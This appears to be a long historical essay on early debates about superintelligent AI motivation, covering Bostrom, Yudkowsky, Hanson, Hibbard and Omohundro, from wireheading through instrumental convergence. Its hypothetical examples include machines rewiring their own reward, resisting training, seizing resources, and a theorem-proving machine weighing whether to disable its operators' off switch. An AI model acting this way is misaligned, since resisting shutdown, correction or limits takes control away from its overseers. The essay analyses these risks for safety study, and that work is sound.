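Suppose the makers of an autopotent machine motivate it with pleasure and pain. They ask it to solve a difficult physics problem and arrange for it to feel pleasure when it succeeds. The machine works on the problem only because it expects the reward. If it is clever, it will notice that it can produce the reward without doing any physics. It could put its circuits into the exact state that success would have produced, or make the pleasure as intense as possible and leave it on indefinitely. Bostrom concluded that the machine wouldn't care about the physics problem, "or any other problem for that matter".

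Now suppose the machine's final goal is to solve the physics problem. It could still switch on its pleasure, or make itself believe it had found the solution, but it would have no reason to do either because it would know that neither would solve the problem. Bostrom inferred that makers should give an autopotent machine a goal outside itself, and that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist".

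"Stable" is a misleading word here. A machine that wants pleasure and floods itself with pleasure has kept its goal and achieved it. It fails only from the point of view of its makers, who wanted it to do physics. Bostrom also went too far when he said that it wouldn't care about any other problem. If it wants the pleasure to last, it has a reason to protect its power supply from its owners.

Hanson suggested another solution on 3 February. In Hanson (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, the machine wants to do what people tell it and also wants to go on wanting this. He credited the idea to *The Society of Mind*, a book by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Bostrom agreed the next day. He had already suggested that a machine's values might include a rule against tampering with its own motivation, but he now thought it misleading to have called that value "external". He sorted goals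 into four kinds:

- Internal states, such as pleasure or believing a theorem.
- Internal sequences, such as pleasure that comes from a virtuous act, or believing a theorem after checking that it is valid.
- External states, such as complexity in the world.
- External sequences, such as complexity that natural evolution has produced without human intervention.

This list improves on the original contrast between pleasure and outside results. A machine that only wants to believe a theorem can plant the belief in itself, but that shortcut fails if the machine wants to believe the theorem as a result of checking the proof, even though this goal is just as internal. A shortcut works only if it satisfies the machine's own goal. Hanson's preference for stability keeps a machine from changing its motives only if the preference is strong enough. If a machine values its present motives at 50 units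 and can get 1,000 units of pleasure by changing them, it will change them.

Bostrom did not explain how to give a machine an outside goal. Its makers can reward it only when they or a sensor detect a success, so the machine might come to want the signal of success instead of success itself.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

The difference between the two machines depends on how each of them scores a change to itself. Suppose a machine is considering these options:

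| Option | Problems solved | Pleasure felt |
|---|---|---|
| Leave its program alone | 10 | 10 |
| Replace its goal with one that is always satisfied | 0 | 1,000 |
| Improve its mathematics | 15 | 15 |

A machine that scores the options by problems solved will improve its mathematics and reject the new goal, because 0 is less than 10. It can predict that it would be delighted with the new goal afterwards, but that delight doesn't count towards the score. A machine that scores the options by the pleasure it will feel accepts the new goal and gets 1,000. Both machines can have the same information and make the same predictions, so extra intelligence would not make them agree.

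As a general rule, an agent adopts a rewrite only if it expects the result to be better by its present goal. If it replaces that goal, it will work for something else afterwards, and usually less of what it now wants will get done. People often reason the same way. The man who was buying medicine for his daughter's fever would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about her, even if he were certain it would make him happier.

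This gives an agent a reason to keep its final goals, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose a government can inspect the physics machine's program and will dismantle any machine that cares only about physics. If the machine keeps physics as its only goal, it will solve no problems. If it adds a second goal, such as improving crops, and divides its time, it might still solve 5. The machine should accept the change, judged by its present goal. Keeping its final goals is an instrumental goal for an agent, so it will change them when the change better serves the final goals it has now.

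Tom Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a version of this argument. They used a model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions for the sake of a numerical score, and compared three ways in which the agent might evaluate its future:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever goal it will have by then. It gives itself a goal that awards everything the top score.
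- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present goal but doesn't predict that a rewrite will change its later choices. It sees no cost in a harmful rewrite, so it may make one.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present goal and does predict how a rewrite would change its choices. It makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal.

The second result adds to Bostrom's argument because it means an agent can lose a goal it would have wanted to keep. The proofs assume an agent that always finds the best available plan. "Harmless" also means harmless to the agent's goal, so a realistic agent would keep a dreadful goal as carefully as any other.

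The argument is also limited to agents that already have a single, settled goal. In December 1998, when Billy Brown claimed that an AI would have only one goal system, Hanson (1998) asked how Brown could know this, and said he knew of many AI programs with conflicting goal systems and an executive module that resolved the conflicts. For such a program, the instruction "score the change by your present goal" is incomplete, because one of its goals may favour the change and another may oppose it.

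Bostrom had discussed the human version of this problem at the end of his 1997 post. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. If drugs let people choose their own desires, Bostrom thought, people's desires about their desires would win. Predicting the distant future would then mainly require knowing the limits set by physics and the higher-order desires of whoever was most powerful when the technology arrived. That is plausible for the smoker, but higher-order desires can conflict too, and the strongest ordinary desire may decide whether a person takes the drug.

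Later critics made related objections. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), a contributor to SL4, a newer mailing list about the singularity, argued that an AI which understood its own motivation and could flip the switches that controlled it would enter a subtle feedback loop, and that its final motives would quite probably not depend on its original ones. This could happen to a machine with a loose collection of drives, but the critic would have to explain why a machine with one clear goal would flip a switch that made it less likely to achieve that goal. Commenting on a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, a reader called Roko accepted that an ideally rational agent would not knowingly change its goal, but said he had seen no evidence that other kinds of mind would become such agents as they modified themselves.

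An agent that wants to keep its goals may also resist training. The SL4 thread *Re: FAI and SSSM*, from December 2002, includes the claim that a simple goal system run on reinforcement would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. Reinforcement works by changing what a system pursues, so a system that judged reinforcement by its current goals would find it undesirable and remove it. Training may therefore not correct an earlier mistake, which gives the makers a reason to get the goals right before the machine can interfere.

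### "A different question"

If these arguments are right, a superintelligence will usually keep the final goals it has when it becomes able to change them. People who believe in moral convergence disagree because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind can check its goals against the truth about what is right. In December 1998 Yudkowsky defended a view of this kind against Bostrom. He held that nobody yet knew what the objective morality was, and that causing a singularity was the right thing to do whatever that morality turned out to be.

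Bostrom objected on 4 December that people already know some moral truths, for example that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He thought it might also be good for people now alive to survive into the new era. He was fairly sure that people ought to postpone the singularity by a year if doing so would dramatically improve everyone's chances of survival.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that people could leave the matter to the superintelligences. The reasoning for saving everyone would bind them too if saving everyone was objectively right, but not if the reasoning was wrong. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if morality did not bind superintelligences at all, but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it". A bad result might kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought delay gave humanity more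 time to wipe itself out.

He also feared that human morality was mistaken, as the belief in a flat Earth had been. Bostrom had pointed out that "good" is a word in a human language, so its meaning may well depend partly on human concerns. On that view, a machine that called something unrelated to those concerns "good" would be using the word to mean something else, not correcting a human mistake.

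Bostrom was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognise good and bad, but he said that whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was "a different question". He noted that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no reason why this combination should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He therefore wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, linked to a morality that placed great value on human survival.

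This is Hume's distinction applied to moral beliefs. Wicked geniuses are only modest evidence for it, because a defender of convergence could say they are not intelligent enough or have made a moral mistake. Better evidence would be someone who fully understands that an act is wrong and feels no reluctance to do it. Philosophers still dispute whether such a person is possible, and some have since defended moral convergence in academic work. But anyone who relies on convergence to make a machine safe needs to show both that the machine would find the moral truth and that it would be motivated by it.

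Yudkowsky (1998) called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer" on 6 December. He asked what would happen if the programmers made a mistake, or if the values they had built in conflicted with what the machine found to be right. He also asked Bostrom to define "human", since a machine with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for an unimaginably long time, forbid them to change themselves, and not even let them relieve their boredom. He wanted programmers to make the AI seek "*correct* answers, not a particular set of answers". Errors in its starting assumptions would then either cancel out or build up. He did not claim to know that they would cancel, but wrote that he hoped and prayed they would.

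Yudkowsky estimated a 1 per cent chance that imposed values could lead to "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. He thought people would also have to ban human intelligence enhancement or impose the same values on enhanced humans. He thought imposing them on humans permanently would reduce the chance by a further factor of 100. He didn't explain where these numbers came from.

Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that a superintelligence could work out how its makers had intended a moral system to apply, so its makers would not need a perfect definition of "human". They would need to choose a moral system that valued human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. He suggested a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule other rules by democratic decision. He conceded that people might be finished if they got the values wrong. Yudkowsky had compared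 the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed getting aboard early and steering it.

Bostrom also said that he would favour human survival even if it were slightly immoral, because people want to survive and it is too much to ask them to engineer their own martyrdom. In his view, the universe has enough resources for some to be set aside for them. He thought a believer in objective morality should want the same protection as insurance, in case human life has great moral value.

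Yudkowsky's warning about rigid definitions is strong and does not depend on moral convergence. If superintelligences never find a morality that motivates them, the exact values that people build in matter even more. Bostrom's reply helps only if the machine wants to follow what its makers intended. A machine that could work out their intentions perfectly might still care only about the literal rule, so its makers must also build in the wish to follow their intentions.

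### Goals from a blank slate

Yudkowsky still had to explain why a machine with no built-in goals would seek correct answers, or do anything. A contributor to the list wrote in *Re: Subjective Morality* (January 1999) that a utilitarian AI needs an unjustified goal called "happiness" to start with, but that an AI looking for objective morality could start with "all goals at zero value". On 24 February 1999, under the subject "FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)", Yudkowsky set out how this would work. He had claimed that certain lines of logic would produce goals whatever goals a system began with, and that this was a formal result. (Bostrom's response to the claim was "What?!?")

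The derivation goes as follows:

1. The machine considers two possibilities. Either some goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of zero. It doesn't know how likely either is.
2. If every goal has zero value, all choices are equally good, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer one choice to another.
3. The machine can therefore act as if some goal, G, has value, though it doesn't know what G is.
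4. It has general rules about goals, such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it". It applies this rule to G and acquires its first definite aim, which is to think about G.

The second step is valid. Let p be the probability that something has value, and let V(a) and V(b) be the expected values of two actions if so. The difference between the actions is

p × [V(a) − V(b)] + (1 − p) × 0

As long as p is above zero, its size doesn't affect which action ranks highest, so the machine would make the same choice whether p were 0.9 or 0.001.

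But the machine doesn't know V(a) or V(b) either. Suppose it is deciding whether to paint things red, and for all it knows the value of doing so is equally likely to be 10 or −10. The expected value is zero, so it has no reason to choose either way. Yudkowsky's fourth step avoids part of this problem. If the machine could find out which value was correct, it would paint if the answer was 10 and do nothing if it was −10, for an average of 5. Finding out is therefore worth up to 5 units. A machine that reasoned like this would want to investigate what is valuable even before it knew anything about the answer.

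But the designers of such a machine must have built it to choose whatever has the highest expected value. A program without that disposition could calculate the same numbers and do nothing with them. The disposition to do what is valuable, whatever that turns out to be, is effectively a final goal, so Yudkowsky had already included the motive he hoped to derive. The investigation would also fail if no fact about the world bears on whether painting things red is valuable.

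In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky described further faults in the argument. It works just as well if everything has a value of 100 instead of zero, since all choices are still equal and only differences in value can guide a choice. He had been treating value as a substance that an outcome contains. He had also assumed, without noticing, that a logic capable of compelling any mind to act must be the same thing people mean by "right". But a machine could in principle reason its way to a goal that people would find horrible or pointless.

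He recalled his earlier answer to the objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic because every "ought" needs an earlier one. He had said that by the same reasoning every cause needs an earlier cause, which would prove that nothing exists. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that values cannot exist at all, but it does not explain how a program with no values would acquire one.

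Another of his 2008 posts, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, argues that no argument would persuade every possible mind. If a physical system responds to an argument by agreeing, an engineer could in principle build a very similar system that responds differently. This is a convincing objection to the claim that all possible minds would converge, but it doesn't settle what the minds people are likely to build would do. A defender of convergence can also reply that a system rigged to ignore a sound argument is not fully rational.

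In February 1999 Bostrom offered Yudkowsky a compromise. People would give a superintelligence respect for human rights as a fundamental value, but also let it think freely about morality. Once it was clever enough not to make stupid mistakes, they would give it full control over its own motives, making it autopotent. If there was an objective morality, the machine would discover it and change its values accordingly. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, but he still preferred goals the machine had reasons for. He feared that a conflict between an imposed goal and the machine's own version of the same goal might drive it insane.

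The compromise was less even-handed than it looked. By Bostrom's 1997 argument, a machine whose final goal was to respect human rights would have no reason to replace that goal if it found that objective morality required something else, unless it also wanted to follow objective morality. The compromise therefore protected people if moral convergence was false, but it may not have given Yudkowsky what he wanted if objective morality existed.

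On 25 February Yudkowsky went further and called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera". He argued that choices depend on knowledge and rules of thumb, so they must change as intelligence grows, even if only in the third decimal place. He thought superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems at all. Human emotions misled people about this, he said, because they affect a person's whole outlook as well as his goals. An angry man wants to hit someone and also thinks worse of him.

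Most of this is compatible with goal preservation, since new knowledge can change a machine's instrumental goals without changing its final goal. The stronger point is that learning can change the concepts used to state a goal. Suppose nineteenth-century engineers had told a machine to keep the ether, the substance thought to carry light, still. Once the machine learned that there was no ether, it could not work out from its goal what to do next. Even an agent determined to keep its goals would have to decide what they meant in light of what it had learned.

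### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's 2008 posts describe his younger self as certain that any superintelligence would do what was right, but his messages from the time are less certain. In December 1998 he hoped for convergence but admitted that he could not rule out the alternative. On 26 November 1999 he wrote on the list that his logic was "good, solid", but that he was a human. He and others were worried that an AI running on that logic might lack common sense and do something dumb to the entire universe.

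Yudkowsky dated his first real doubt to 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalled wondering whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless". His old argument ignored the possibility that life was meaningless, because nothing could then be right or wrong. But people would still have preferences, which would give them a motive to oppose his project now. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding his new Singularity Institute and presumably did not want to die whether or not life had meaning. He began working out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not derive motives from pure logic. At the time he saw this as fixing a small flaw in a good theory.

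In September 2000 a subscriber posting as Zero Powers asked the Extropians list why an AI would want to be friendly to people. He wrote that if he were a superintelligence, he would resent lesser minds that bothered him with their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky replied on 5 September that Zero Powers would feel this way because humans evolved to detect cheats and avoid exploitation. Yudkowsky now thought that all supergoals were ultimately arbitrary by default, in which case a superintelligence "should do what we ask it to, for lack of anything better to do".

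That was a considerable change from December 1998, but it was a poor reason to expect obedience, because a machine with nothing better to do also has no reason to do as it is told. Yudkowsky gave a better answer on 7 September, after Jon Reeves had asked why an AI would want to be *unfriendly*, since exterminating billions of people would take a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky replied that it would have no such motive, and that the danger was that it might see no particular difference between people and other matter and "use us for spare parts". He said friendliness would be among its goals "because the programming team put it there".

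Reeves had also expected an AI to value diversity, as he thought most intelligent beings did. Yudkowsky asked how that goal would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". He asked several others much the same question that month. When Michael Lorrey predicted that an AI would work for people in order to earn its independence, Yudkowsky pointed out that Lorrey had not explained where the desire for independence came from. When Eugene Leitl said that AIs would spread and diversify, Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make this useful, and could think of only an explicit drive to reproduce. Leitl could have answered by appealing to selection, as Hanson had in 1998.

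Zero Powers doubted that a mind without interests of its own would have enough curiosity to become superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would seek knowledge to grant human wishes better, and that minds in general needed only goals and a model of reality, not pleasure. Leitl objected on 1 October that being better at manipulating reality also helps a hostile mind, and that "friendly" means different things to different people. Both points are correct. Curiosity can serve almost any goal, so a machine that finds it useful is not necessarily friendly.

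On 5 September Yudkowsky also argued that a program not yet clever enough to avoid mistakes should be able to recognise this, and would help its programmers add safeguards against mistakes that "would interfere with its own goals". In effect he was now relying on goal preservation, nineteen months after calling a constant goal system a chimera. The safeguards would protect people only if the AI's goals were already the right ones.

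Yudkowsky still had not given up on objective morality. On 6 September Zero Powers asked how an AI would stay focused on friendliness once it began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky answered that if there was no objective morality, the questions had no answers and would do no harm, and that if there was one, the programmers' initial suggestions "will get junked anyway". He added that his own goals covered both cases and that he would try to share this attitude with the AI. But if programmers have to give an AI the attitude that makes it abandon friendliness for objective morality, its response to moral truth also depends on how they design it.

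The next year Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would produce a benevolent AI. But according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he still regarded this work as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", and had not admitted that his earlier view was wrong in any important way. He gradually came to think it more likely that he had been mistaken, but in 2002 he still thought his original plan might have worked.

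In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he traced the final break to a science-fiction story he was writing. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought behind them. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and came to see all three as "optimization processes", which narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. An artificial one would need a model that linked actions to outcomes and a function that scored the outcomes. With a different function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future.

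Yudkowsky then concluded that his old design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This follows fairly naturally from the blank-slate argument. A machine that doesn't know what is valuable, but expects to find out, has a reason to collect things that would help with almost any answer, and if it never finds an answer, it will keep collecting them.

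He warned that he wasn't sure of the order of these events or even the years. A commenter who remembered the period thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and recalled feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. The two accounts may describe different changes. The messages of September 2000 show that Yudkowsky had decided by then that programmers should supply the goal of friendliness. By his own account, he did not accept until 2002 or later that a superintelligence without the right goal would certainly not find its way to morality.

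In 2003, others were still arguing about the earlier position. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI, and a defender replied that the guidelines concerned minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered in *SIAI critique* that "values can only be derived from values". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, published in May 2004, Yudkowsky treated friendliness as the part of the problem "that says what we want" and the theory of Friendly AI as the means of achieving it. He compared the two to wanting to fly to London and knowing how a Boeing 747 works.

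By 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky was calling his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence of SIs" a mistake. He wrote on SL4 that he would have made it even if nobody on the Extropians list had pestered him about the subject. He blamed his parents and others for repeatedly telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and in defending himself against it he had come to believe something equally false about machines. If intelligence and kindness do go together in people, the cause may be the brains and upbringing that people share, which a machine need not have.

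In the same message he rejected the idea, which Clemmensen had defended in 1998, that a superintelligence must be completely unpredictable. He said he had believed this himself when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him, but would now set a Friendly AI running only if he could make a very strong prediction about its effects. Another subscriber, Justin Corwin, had been looking for a way to tell investors what AI was likely to do for them. Yudkowsky suggested that it was likely to turn the solar system into paperclips, and that getting it to do something for people would take "a little more work".

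## 2003 to 2012: from the demand for a motive to motives that most goals supply

Bostrom had published the paperclip example the year before Yudkowsky's message, in the same 2003 paper that defines superintelligence. He warned there that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. People are rarely willing slaves, but he saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose top goal was to serve humanity and which had no wish to free itself. He thought it just as possible that a superintelligence would want only to make as many paperclips as it could, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team might build such a machine by making a big mistake in its goal system. It would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

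This machine isn't hostile to people. Clemmensen had made the same point about side effects in 1996, but his machine's goal was unlimited intelligence, which already sounds alarming. The paperclip example shows that a machine can be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless. The danger comes from the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, because no number is ever enough, and the machine cares about everything else, including people, only as material, help or hindrance.

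Bostrom picked the paperclip goal because it was arbitrary, and the example doesn't show that anyone is likely to build such a machine. A real manufacturer wants a certain number of paperclips at a certain price. Bostrom also described a less obvious failure, in which a superintelligence creates a world that people today might think desirable but that lacks something essential to human flourishing. That mistake seems more likely, since the designers would have been aiming at something good.

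In his reply to critics that year, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom conceded that "When Machines Outsmart Humans" was a bad title for his earlier article. One critic, Ellen Jenkins, had complained that "outsmart" implied that the machines would be hostile and plot to depose people, which Bostrom said he hadn't meant.

### The giant cheesecake fallacy

Yudkowsky turned the demand for a motive into a general rule of argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he had drafted by August 2006 and published in 2008. He imagines someone who reasons that more intelligence lets you make larger cheesecakes, that a superintelligence could therefore make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. The conclusion doesn't follow, because this person hasn't explained why a superintelligence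 would want to make them.

Yudkowsky then gave three arguments that people make seriously and that have the same gap:

- An AI could overcome all human resistance and wipe out humanity, so people should not build it.
- An AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives, so people should build it.
- AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people, so people will have nothing left to do.

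Each of these forecasts also needs the premise that the AI would decide to act that way, so the rule counts against hopeful forecasts as much as fearful ones. But the rule only identifies a missing premise, which is sometimes easy to supply. If firms build machines that follow orders and then order them to do people's jobs, that gives the machines the motive the third forecast needs. Yudkowsky said that the arguments were fallacious when "considered in isolation without supporting argument". Colin Allen, in a commentary on Yudkowsky's work, took him to mean that anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome commits the fallacy. That reading is too broad. It would mean that Yudkowsky commits the fallacy himself, because he wrote in the same chapter that an AI which neither hated nor loved people could still use their atoms for something else.

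People who notice that a motive is missing may supply a bad one. Yudkowsky's example was the old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. If someone asks the illustrator why an insect would want her, he might answer that advanced aliens would re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. That answer repeats his mistake, because an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to make that change.

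Yudkowsky also applied the rule to the claim that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any part of its own code. He replied that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily want to, since agents usually have reason to keep their goals.

He admitted that separating capability from motive was itself somewhat anthropomorphic, because not everything that produces results has a part that corresponds to a motive. He preferred to ask which outcomes a system steers towards. For example, when a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where they will end up. He knows the destination because his friend offered to take him there, and he could not have learned it by watching how well his friend drives.

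### Would a machine that knows what people want also want it?

The chapter's example of a technical failure came from Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that designers make human happiness the basic value of a superintelligence. The machine would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and learn by reinforcement to produce more of it. Yudkowsky asked whether it might classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as the same kind of thing as a smiling human. If so, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

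Hibbard objected as soon as he saw the draft. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. He also said he had since revised his 2001 proposal so that the machine would keep learning from people how to recognise their emotions.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, as even an ordinary neural network could. He doubted that it would *classify* them as its makers hoped. In a message that Hibbard quoted at length on 15 June 2006, he imagined an AI that learns from fifteen examples. Three are smiles, marked as good, and twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Later, as a superintelligence, it comes across smiley faces. A rule that counts only human smiles as good fits all fifteen examples, and so does a rule that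 also counts smiley faces. The AI can see the difference under either rule. The examples don't determine which rule it has learned, and more computing power wouldn't change that.

Hibbard answered that people agree on most classifications, and that practically everyone agrees a smiley face isn't a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. Yudkowsky had already considered this and objected that the machine would also have to decide what counted as agreement, which might include tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

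Another subscriber to SL4, Robin Lee Powell, thought that a machine told to make people happy would switch on their pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard replied on 8 June that he meant long-term life satisfaction, which people recognise in those who have love, meaningful work and good conversation. He said the machine would recognise it too, and asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something to them that Powell could clearly see they wouldn't want.

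Powell answered, "Because *I* care about what people say they want." The machine cared only about making them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account.

The outcome depends on how the machine takes a person's objection into account. Suppose a man objects to the treatment today but, once treated, would say every day for forty years that he is delighted. A machine that adds up the satisfaction he expresses will treat him despite one day's objection, while a machine that requires his consent beforehand will leave him alone. The two could understand him equally well and make the same predictions, but they would act differently because their goals differ.

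Powell and Yudkowsky were right that recognising what people want doesn't produce a wish to provide it. But Hibbard also had a good point. If a machine had an excellent grasp of human concepts, its designers wouldn't have to define happiness themselves, provided they could connect the machine's goal to its own understanding of what people mean by the word. Neither side showed how easy that connection would be to make. Finding out how often training picks out the intended rule takes experiments, and in 2006 they had only invented examples.

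### Omohundro's drives

Yudkowsky's rule required anyone who feared a superintelligence to identify its motive, which was hard to do without knowing its final goal. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, published in February 2008, offered a general answer. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

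Omohundro explained the argument in a ten-minute talk that March, using the example of a robot whose only goal was to play chess. Unless its makers were very careful, he said, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His argument did not depend on what the goal was or how engineers had built the system, as long as the system chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

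That condition excludes ordinary chess programs, which choose only among moves on a board. Such a program could beat every human alive without having any of Omohundro's drives, because it has no model of anything outside the game. His argument applies to a chess robot that also considers how it could avoid being unplugged.

He began with self-improvement. If the robot finds a more efficient algorithm, it will play better for the rest of its existence. It will therefore want to understand its own workings, and it will treat any barrier to changing them as a problem to solve. If its makers gave it a revulsion to altering its own code, it might build another program to do the altered calculations. The robot will have this drive only if it expects to exist long enough for the improvement to be worth the effort. It will also work around the revulsion only if the revulsion is separate from its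 goal. A robot whose final goal included staying as it was made would have no reason to build the other program.

Omohundro next argued that such systems would make their goals explicit and act more like the rational agents of economic theory, which give each outcome a number and choose whatever has the highest expected value. He supported this by pointing to the danger of circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, using up petrol. If he will pay a dollar for each move, a rival can collect three dollars and leave him where he started. A machine that can inspect itself has a reason to remove such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. How strong that reason is depends on whether it expects to meet such rivals and how difficult the repair would be. Consistency doesn't supply a goal either, since a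 machine could consistently prefer to be idle.

The third drive is to protect the goal itself. Omohundro listed some exceptions and credited one to Carl Shulman, a researcher who later worked with the Singularity Institute. In that exception, a machine might acquire a desire for revenge, even revenge that would set back its other goals, and show it to rivals to deter them from attacking. Omohundro also expected machines to protect their means of measuring success. A machine has this drive only if its goal is something like winning games, rather than a high number in the register that counts the wins, a distinction Bostrom had drawn in 1997.

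A robot whose goal is to play chess will act to prevent anyone from switching it off or destroying it, because it could then no longer play. It doesn't need to fear death, but its survival has to make a difference to the chess. If its goal is only that somebody plays its games, and an equally good robot will take them over, the goal gives it no reason to protect itself.

Finally, Omohundro argued that AI systems would want more space, time, matter and energy, and would use them efficiently, because more of them would help with almost any goal. He added that such a system wouldn't particularly care whom it hurt in getting them. This argument also assumes that the machine can always put more resources to use and that its goal includes nothing that counts against harming people. A Utrecht University project, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), interpreted Omohundro as claiming that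 for these systems the goal always justifies the means. That is a fair description of a robot that cares only about chess, but not of one that also wants to avoid hurting anyone, because it would consider a plan worse if it hurt people.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) stated the idea more cautiously and called it instrumental convergence. Its thesis is that achieving certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent might struggle to resist. He gave the example that most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it.

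He discussed five of these goals and gave reasons why an agent might not pursue them:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around. But software that can copy itself may not care what happens to any one copy.
- **Keeping its final goals.** An agent might still change them to win trust, for example by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting its partners check that it has done so.
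- **Improving its own thinking.** Better thinking makes for better plans, but it costs time and energy. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain.
- **Better technology.** Whether a technology is better depends on what the agent wants. Handloom weavers who expected mechanical looms to make their skills worthless had good reasons to oppose them.
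- **Resources.** Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to defend the planet, or to calculate how best to run it. But expansion may not be worth the cost if the agent lacks cheap ways to expand or if rivals have already taken what is there.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have especially strong reasons to improve technology and gather resources. He conceded that if it might have rivals, strategic considerations would complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understood. The number of powerful machines, which he and Hanson had disagreed about in 1996, therefore affects which motives a machine has as well as who could stop it.

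Instrumental convergence partly answers Clemmensen's claim that nobody can predict a superintelligence. Bostrom suggested three ways to predict what one would do. People might know what goal its designers had successfully built in, or it might have inherited its motives from a copied human brain. If neither was true, people could still predict that it would pursue the instrumental goals that help with most final goals. They couldn't predict its particular actions, because it might find methods that nobody had thought of.

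The thesis's weak point is the phrase "a wide range". LessWrong's wiki entry *Basic AI drives* mentions some goals that would limit a machine's growth, such as using as few resources as possible or being as unintelligent as possible. These may be rare among all the goals a machine could have, but engineers don't choose goals at random. They could pick a rare one on purpose, or their methods could usually produce one. The thesis is therefore most useful when the makers have little control over the goal. Later researchers tried to replace "a wide range" with a theorem.

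### A machine that only proves theorems

Suppose a machine has ten years in which to prove as many theorems as it can, and proves 100 a year on its present computers. If it spends all ten years on proofs, it will prove 1,000. If it instead spends the first year earning money for more computers, which let it prove 300 a year, it will prove 2,700 in the remaining nine. The machine therefore has a good reason to get money and computers, even though it has no liking for either.

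Now suppose it can't buy more computers, and learns that its operators will switch it off after two years. If it lets them, it will prove 200 theorems. Say it could instead try to disable the switch, with an even chance of running for the full ten years, but the operators would shut it down immediately if it failed. By trying, it expects to prove 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 theorems, so it will try. If its chance of success were below one in five, it would do better to spend its two years on mathematics.

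Small changes to the case remove these reasons. If the machine has only until tomorrow evening, it has no time to earn money. If it chooses only among the steps of a proof, as an ordinary theorem-proving program does, it can't consider the switch. And if its goal is for theorems to exist, no matter who proves them, it may have reason to allow its own replacement. If the operators plan to replace it with a program that proves 150 a year, letting them do so yields 200 + 8 × 150 = 1,400 theorems, while disabling the switch yields at most 1,000.

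Giving the machine just one theorem to prove may not make it safe. In a familiar example, repeated by the Longterm Wiki, a program whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, turns the Earth into computers to do it. Bostrom argued that a machine might not stop even when it had finished. If it had to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could keep recounting them, since each count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would go on acquiring resources for more checks as long as this had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. The same could happen with a machine told to paint one fence. But if its goal also included a small penalty for using electricity, the checking would soon stop being worthwhile.

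### From having a reason to acting on it

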